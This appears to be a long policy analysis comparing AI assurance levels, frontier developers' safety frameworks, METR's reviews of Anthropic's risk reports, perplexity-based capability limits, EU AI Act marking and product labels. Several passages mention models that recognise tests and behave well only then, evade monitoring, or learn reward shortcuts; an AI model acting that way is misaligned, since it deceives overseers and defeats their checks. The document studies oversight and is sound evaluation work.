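Access, breadth, duration, independence and resistance to deception all increase with each level, but a real audit can be high on some of these and low on others. A laboratory might spend a year with one model's weights and training data, remove its safeguards and study its internal workings, but have no information about the company's other models, computing hardware or management. Its access to that model would be at Level 3, but its view of the company would be below Level 1.

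If auditors treat each level as a set of minimum requirements, as evaluators do with EALs, this audit gets Level 1 at most. That is fair for the company as a whole. If the audit would catch nine in ten problems in the model it examined, but half of the company's possible problems are elsewhere, it would catch only 45% of all problems. A clean result would then lower the official's 20% estimate only to about 12%. But a hospital that uses only this model, and starts with the same 20% doubt about it, could lower its estimate to about 2%. The same audit justifies different amounts of confidence in these two claims, and a single level can describe only one of them.

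Another team could spend the same year interviewing staff and reading incident records throughout the company, but only make ordinary queries to its models. This audit might also get Level 1, but a government worried about reckless management would learn far more from it than from the year spent on one model.

Separate ratings for all five features would partly repeat one another, because resistance to deception depends heavily on access and breadth. For example, nobody can rule out a hidden training run without a broad view of the company's computing. Independence is much less tied to the other features, since an auditor who sees everything may still be a friend of the people being audited.

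A small fix would be to give each major claim its own level instead of grading the whole audit. The proposal already sorts risks into four categories, so a certificate could list Level 3 for one and Level 1 for another. This short assurance profile would let auditors examine the more dangerous risks more thoroughly. Companies could then advertise only their best-audited category, so the scheme would need a minimum level for every category.

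### METR agrees with Anthropic for different reasons

Recent reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, show how much an auditor's conclusion can contain. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other things, the danger that its models pursue their own aims and cause a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its rating of this misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

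Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It also expects its safeguards to prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic bases "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence, each of which it describes only as making the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are reasonably independent. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could undermine more than one line of evidence, and Anthropic lists that possibility among its limitations.

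*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

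A certificate that read "risk low, Level 1" would have shown that METR agreed with the rating and that its confidence was limited. It would have omitted METR's reason for agreeing, which matters most for how long the conclusion will hold. A more capable model may still be safe if safeguards keep the risk low, but the conclusion may fail with the next model if the risk is low because the current model's capabilities are limited. The certificate would also have omitted METR's doubts about the monitoring, which are probably the finding Anthropic could act on most directly.

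### More access, less published evidence

In November METR published a second pair of documents, about the danger that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for models as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

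The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's own report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

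| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report, scores of unreleased models, training metrics, interviews |
| Scale of the work | "Relatively lightweight" | 12 August to 29 October |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

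Neither project fits the proposed scale well. The October review relied on a single document and included no model testing, so it falls short of Level 1 in that respect. However, the authors place access to such detailed internal documents at Level 2. The November assessment resembles Level 2 in its length, interviews and use of internal records. But Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's tests, and Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

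An AI Assurance Level also leaves out how much of the evidence the public can check. METR saw far more for the November assessment but could publish less of what mattered. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can learn more about the limits of the work from that table than from an assurance level.

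Other METR projects give some support to a scale on which breadth and access rise together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered whole companies instead of single models. METR (2026) later said that the breadth of that analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It considers regular assessments of companies much more promising than separate assessments of each model at release.

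The spring reviews gave separate findings instead of a grade. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis. METR had already reviewed an earlier version of the report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text to resemble the later version (METR, 2026). Separate findings are useful because a company can add missing information quickly, while a weakness in the reasoning may take new research to fix.

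### Employee-like access and disputed independence

Anthropic has since given a METR team "employee-like" access, which the October reviewers did not have (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It asks evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

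Gyges (2026) finds these conditions insufficient and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. He says that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

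METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests it is not merely a friendly reviewer, though outsiders can't tell whether a more distant auditor would have been harsher. Either way, a scale must account for the fact that more access can mean less independence. Evaluators who work inside a company for months learn more about it, but they also get to know the people they are judging. A single level would either ignore this problem or let it cancel the benefit of access, whereas separate ratings for access and independence would show both.

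### Evidence in place of a grade

No auditor appears to have announced an audit at a named AI Assurance Level by early December 2026, although some earlier assessments had met Level 1, according to the proposal. AVERI does not intend to do the audits itself. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that it is a think tank and isn't looking for large companies as customers. He expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new ones, to do them. At the time, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, partly from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

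The most serious challenge to the plan comes from Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make claims about loss of control that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do and to publish as much of their evidence as they can.

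Her objection applies to a profile of grades as much as to a single level. If an evaluator publishes only a judgement, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can safely hire a lenient evaluator. If evaluators also publish their evidence, outside scientists can check the reasoning, and rival companies can copy safety methods they could not easily discuss in private.

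Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make full openness impossible, and the November redactions show how much can remain hidden. Where evidence has to stay secret, outsiders can judge an evaluator only by the conditions it worked under, such as what it saw, how long it had, who paid and who could veto its report. An AI Assurance Level reduces these conditions to one digit, although half a page would be enough to list them.

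## Frontier laboratories: safety levels, risk categories and a proposed single yardstick

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a scale that grades their own frontier models by how much harm the models could do and sets out the protections required at each level. A higher grade means more danger, as a higher DO-178C level does. These grades are not certificates, because the developer writes the scale, runs most of the tests and decides when a model has crossed a threshold.

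A customer who hears that a model runs under "AI Safety Level 3" may easily mistake this for a sign of quality, when it means that the company considers the model dangerous enough to need that level's protections. Customers have also had little other information to rely on. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most details about AI's risks have come from the companies themselves.

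### From one ladder to four thresholds

Anthropic modelled its first scale, from September 2023, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to match containment to the danger of a pathogen. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a basic ability to act autonomously. Anthropic postponed defining the higher levels, but promised to set the tests for each one by the time it developed models at the level below.

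This scale put unrelated dangers at the same level. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon needs filters on its answers, but such filters do little about a model that can copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the company dismantled the scale. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the autonomous abilities it had in mind didn't need ASL-3 protections after all, and made them a reason for further testing instead. From then on, "ASL" referred only to a set of safeguards, no longer also to the model. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

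A developer that writes its own scale can also change it just before it has to comply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Eight days later, the company released its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic explained that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It argued that these people would be more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make the change.

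Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
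| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Access and ability that make catastrophic sabotage plausible | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replacing all the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, research stronger security and get outside review |

The thresholds have no common numbering, and "ASL" now describes only the protections that existing models already have. For future models, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and instead wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets safeguards change as attacks do, but the company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It also presents its strictest requirements as recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It argues that if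 careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the risks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical and took the highest rating as the model's overall grade. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was rated low for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy but medium for persuasion, so its overall grade was medium. A reader who saw only that grade would not have known it came from persuasion and might have worried about weapons.

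In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower grades and moved persuasion out of the framework. The revised framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "high" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "critical" could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections.

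Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" within each risk domain. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and it takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google tests for early warning signs, so a model can reach an alert threshold before it reaches the critical level. The framework also treats the theft of a model separately from its misuse by customers.

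These profiles only partly overlap. OpenAI's "high" for biology is close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, since both concern help for people with basic training. But Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. A reader could therefore compare only some of the three companies' ratings, and those only roughly.

### One model's ratings

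Developers usually publish a system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, with each new model. The findings below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September.

| Risk | Finding |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Threshold reached |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Threshold not reached, with some uncertainty |
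| Automated AI research | Risk low, with the model well below human researchers |
| Misalignment | Risk low, previously very low |
| Cyberattacks | Strongest overall abilities of any model Anthropic had released |

The weapons ratings describe what the model can do, whereas the research and misalignment ratings describe how much risk remains. Anthropic changed the misalignment rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. That rating therefore partly reflects Anthropic's confidence in its own evidence, so the profile combines how dangerous the model is with how sure the company is of its assessment.

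A single level would hide more. If Anthropic still assigned each model a level, this model's abilities with known weapons alone would put it at ASL-3, and that level would not have changed when Anthropic became more worried about misalignment.

Fable and Mythos are also the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that block many requests about biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has looser filters. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The ratings of the model's abilities apply to both versions, but a stranger's chance of getting help with a weapon depends on which version they can use.

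### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, on the grounds that the rate of AI progress had doubled. A model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" this pace, AI's own contribution must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Since July, a steady pace has not counted, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admits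 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the decision through the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 2 November the company wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner notes that the system card and the announcement can both be true, because the card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's research as a whole.

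There is a good case for acting on expectations, because by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had noticed a previous acceleration only after it happened. The hazard class of the 737 MAX's flight control software stayed the same until after two crashes.

But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can a measurement. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. Even people who saw the full evidence found it hard to interpret, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, according to METR. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the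 July models had not crossed the threshold.

The practical consequences are also uncertain. The policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic has said that it met this threshold as a company but that its newest released model did not, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies. Anthropic also does not have to pause. It commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model.

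### The case for perplexity

Later in November, OpenAI proposed a limit that all developers could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

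A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

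Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

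Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict huge amounts of data. On this view, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities, while other tests measure some of the results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

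A shared limit could also keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its strongest models in September weakened its competitive position. But Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Choosing the limit would be difficult because developers can't easily tell which abilities a model will have, even if they can forecast its loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

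### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The clearest limitation is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists some of Kaplan's examples, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

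| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart and differ little in loss. A limit just beyond their level of loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and little else in those years.

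A measure that ignored pretraining would also have missed recent gains. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss gains made elsewhere, and thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits. Pretraining has since started improving again, and its loss at OpenAI has fallen sharply since GPT-5.2.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change the figure through how they set up training or format the test. Even an innocent choice about how to split text into tokens can change it. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token will be 1 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. But each company tests on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how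 fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. An independent body could test every company's models on the same secret text, but it would need access to unreleased models.

He also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit applied only to pretraining. He thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developers never wanted.

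The size of this loophole is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold, and companies that could improve their models in no other way might get more out of reinforcement learning than they do now. Even so, a limit that slowed progress by a third could give safety researchers useful extra time.

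Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, which is closer to a profile. A model with an ordinary loss that was unusually good at deceiving its monitors would stand out. But developers would have to agree on three limits, and only loss already has a published record going back to GPT-3.5. The two companies are closer than this suggests. According to Kaplan, Pachocki would base the limits on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan's own main evidence against loss is another single number, the capability index. They differ more on who should check the figures. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post discusses outside evaluators who work inside the companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks.

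## Marks, grades and labels for AI models and products

Most organisations that buy AI buy a finished product, and few sellers provide anything like a frontier developer's risk report. Suppose a small company builds a tool that ranks CVs and wants to sell it to employers across Europe. The company could have a CE mark on the tool, a certificate for how it manages AI, a published grade for the language model inside the tool, and a label with several ratings. These would cover different things, and an employer could easily take any of them as proof that the tool treats applicants fairly.

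### The CE mark

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for those it classes as high-risk, and demands little or nothing of the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. The requirements cover matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets them all gets an ungraded CE mark, the same mark that toys and electrical goods carry in Europe.

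The CV company awards the mark to itself. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks its development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity and must keep it for ten years. The table summarises the different routes for other products, based on the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

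| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

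A notified body is an organisation that an EU government has designated to carry out these assessments. According to the European Commission's *Article 48*, if a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE letters and must also appear in advertising that mentions the mark. An employer who knows this rule can tell an outside assessment from a self-assessment, but the two marks look much the same to anyone else.

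The dates come from July 2026 amendments (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) that postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, which concerns the organisation more than the product.

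If the other standards are still missing when the rules begin, makers of face recognition software will have to hire a notified body, unless the Commission has issued specifications to use instead. The CV company may assess itself either way. Without a standard for accuracy, it would have to decide how accurate its tool needs to be, and a competitor could put the same mark on a much worse tool.

Providers that need a notified body may generally choose any one and pay its fees, much as Common Criteria vendors choose a laboratory. To limit shopping around, the Act requires a notified body to inform the others when it refuses or withdraws its approval, so a provider can't quietly take a rejected system elsewhere. A public authority assesses systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

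The amendments go further for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission instead of hiring a notified body itself, though it still pays for the assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the delegation if the body does it badly.

Self-assessment for CV tools is cheaper for small companies and saves notified bodies a large amount of work. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses too, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

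### A certificate for the organisation

An employer that wants more than the company's own assurances might ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI. An independent body audits the company's leadership, planning, risk management, operations and efforts to improve. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) summarises a companion standard that sets extra requirements for these certification bodies, including their competence.

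The certificate covers the management system, not any model or product. Auditors might confirm that the CV company has a procedure for finding discrimination in its rankings and that staff follow it, but they do not certify that the rankings are fair. A company with excellent procedures can still sell a poor tool, although it is more likely to notice the tool's faults.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to show how much a plain finding of conformity leaves out. They broke the standard into 159 questions and applied them to Meridian Robotics, an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. They wrote the company's policies, risk records and internal messages, with some deliberate contradictions.

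Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%. (It also had seven major nonconformities, so a real auditor would not have certified it yet.) Surve and colleagues then scored the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- traceability, meaning how well records support it
- operationalisation, meaning how consistently staff carry it out
- monitoring
- improvement
- integration across the different parts of the robot system

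They rated assurance as "High" if the last three scores, for monitoring, improvement and integration, averaged at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers, about a third, reached that level. A control that staff document perfectly and always apply, but that scores 2 on each of those three, conforms with only "Medium" assurance.

The exact share means little because the company is fictional, a single analyst derived the questions, and Surve and colleagues chose the threshold. When they tried four other ways of defining "High", the number of conforming answers that qualified ranged from 32 to 66. Their "High" is also narrower than assurance in the strict sense, since it ignores how good the records are. A low score means only that the evidence did not show anyone monitoring a control, improving it or connecting it with the rest of the system, not that the control failed.

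Meridian had thoroughly tested its robots' emergency stops and stopping distances, but nobody monitored how well its AI models performed in service. The scope of its management system also excluded the communication network that carried the robots' stop commands. A reader of the certificate would need the scope statement to discover this exclusion, just as buyers of a certified firewall needed the security target.

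Surve and colleagues also applied their questions to a real accident. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Public records were enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities, which is unsurprising because the records are investigations of a failure. Surve and colleagues compare two nonconformities that were both rated "major". The one about how Cruise communicated and disclosed information calls for better disclosure rules, while the one about how the car decided to move after a collision calls for new control software. An engineer or regulator therefore needs to know more than the shared grade.

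### AILuminate: one grade above twelve

The CV company may advertise that it uses a safe language model and quote the model's AILuminate grade. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released AILuminate in 2024. The test sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. Other AI models check whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

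The first full version compares a model's share of violating responses with that of a reference system based on small open-weight models.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference share |

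The overall grade combines the categories, so good results in some can offset bad results in others. Suppose each category has 1,000 prompts and the reference system breaks the rules on 20 in each, or 240 in total. Model A breaks the rules on 13 prompts in every category, or 156 in total. Model B breaks them on 5 prompts in each of eleven categories but on 100 in the twelfth, self-harm, or 155 in total.

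| | Each of eleven categories | Self-harm | Total | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13 (Good) | 13 (Good) | 156 | Good |
| Model B | 5 (Very Good) | 100 (Poor) | 155 | Good |

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any grade based on a total. A company that runs a counselling service should avoid Model B, while one that summarises contracts might well prefer it. MLCommons also publishes grades for each category, so a careful buyer can find the difference, but an advertiser can still choose to quote only the overall grade.

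A floor would solve part of the problem. If no model with a "Poor" category could be graded higher than "Fair" overall, Model B's developer would have to fix its answers about self-harm before claiming a good grade. But a model could then lose a good grade over a hazard that hardly matters in most of its uses.

Even a full set of category grades would not help much with the CV tool. The benchmark tests whether a model gives harmful answers to hazardous prompts, not whether it ranks a woman's CV below a man's with the same qualifications. The grades are also relative, so "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference system, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

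### Two German profiles

VDE SPEC 90012, which the German engineering association VDE published with partners in 2022, describes a label with separate ratings for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, and no overall grade. The label is modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. If the CV tool did well on privacy and badly on fairness, an employer would see both ratings.

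Each rating still combines several findings. The specification breaks every value down into criteria, then into indicators, and finally into observable facts that an assessor can check. For transparency, an assessor might ask whether the company has documented where its training data came from, and choose from answers that range from full documentation to none. Combining those answers into a single transparency rating requires its own rule. A profile with five ratings therefore still combines findings, but within each value instead of across all five, which is an improvement if the answers within a value have more in common than the five values do.

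The label describes a product but doesn't set minimum ratings for selling it. A buyer or regulator can set those, and an employer could demand a better fairness rating than a factory that uses AI to sort screws would. But a seller with a poor rating has little reason to show a voluntary label. The same is true of security labels for devices.

The *AI Assessment Catalog*, first published in German in 2021 by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor first decides how much harm a failure in each dimension could cause. A dimension with little potential for harm needs no detailed examination, so the screw factory would not need a long investigation of fairness. For the other dimensions, the developer sets targets, explains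 its measures and provides evidence, and the assessor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The assessor then looks at all the dimensions together, because improving one can harm another. For example, the CV company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to test whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Collecting that information improves fairness but reduces privacy. Averaging the two ratings can't show whether the company made a sensible choice, because that depends on how much data it collected, how well it protected the data and what it learned.

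The catalogue therefore uses a written judgement where other schemes use a formula. This suits difficult cases, and a reader who disagrees can see why the assessor accepted a weakness. It also makes results harder to compare, because two competent assessors may weigh fairness and privacy differently. They would reach the same result with a formula, but that result would not necessarily be better.

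### An overall grade from outside assessors

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for outside assessors that ends with one grade for a whole AI system. The assessors interview everyone from the company's leaders to the people affected by the system, and collect data, code and documents. They then rate each stage of the system's life, from the first idea to monitoring after launch, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

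Each topic gets one rating for the process and another for the outcome. The CV company may have asked recruiters how they sort applications and got their approval for the new tool, which would earn a high rating for process. If recruiters then found that the tool disrupted their work, the outcome would get a low rating. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues particularly liked this separation because people usually argue over which of the two an assessment should cover.

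| Overall grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assessors had too little access to evaluate the system |
| 2 | They had enough access, and the system falls short of basic expectations |
| 3 | The system meets basic expectations, without evidence of best practice |
| 4 | The system meets best practice and the state of the art |

Grades 2 to 4 rate the quality of the system and its development, while grade 1 indicates that assessors lacked access. An excellent system gets a 1 if its owner refuses to share documents, but a system that assessors know to be bad gets a 2. This gives companies a reason to share documents, but a buyer could wrongly conclude that the system graded 1 is worse.

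Any overall grade of this kind also depends on how much the weakest stage counts. Suppose a system scores 4 on six stages and 1 on the seventh, monitoring. The mean is about 3.6, which looks excellent, while a rule that takes the lowest rating gives 1. There is a good argument for using the lowest rating here, because excellent work on data and modelling won't help a company notice that its tool has stopped working as intended. But a low rating for how the team first justified the project may matter much less once the product has worked well for years.

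Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four employees of a large company about a tool that tagged its documents, and seven people about a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The document tool's developers had not properly consulted its intended users, and one interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it badly in testing, and the company never deployed it. An outside assessment at the start could have exposed this problem much more cheaply than one at the end.

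The trial gives little evidence about the grade itself. Kim and colleagues did not collect training data, performance results or documentation in either case, so they tested the interviews far better than the ratings of outcomes. They did not interview anyone from the affected communities. They also used the first case to help write the rating scale, so that case could not be an independent test of the scale.

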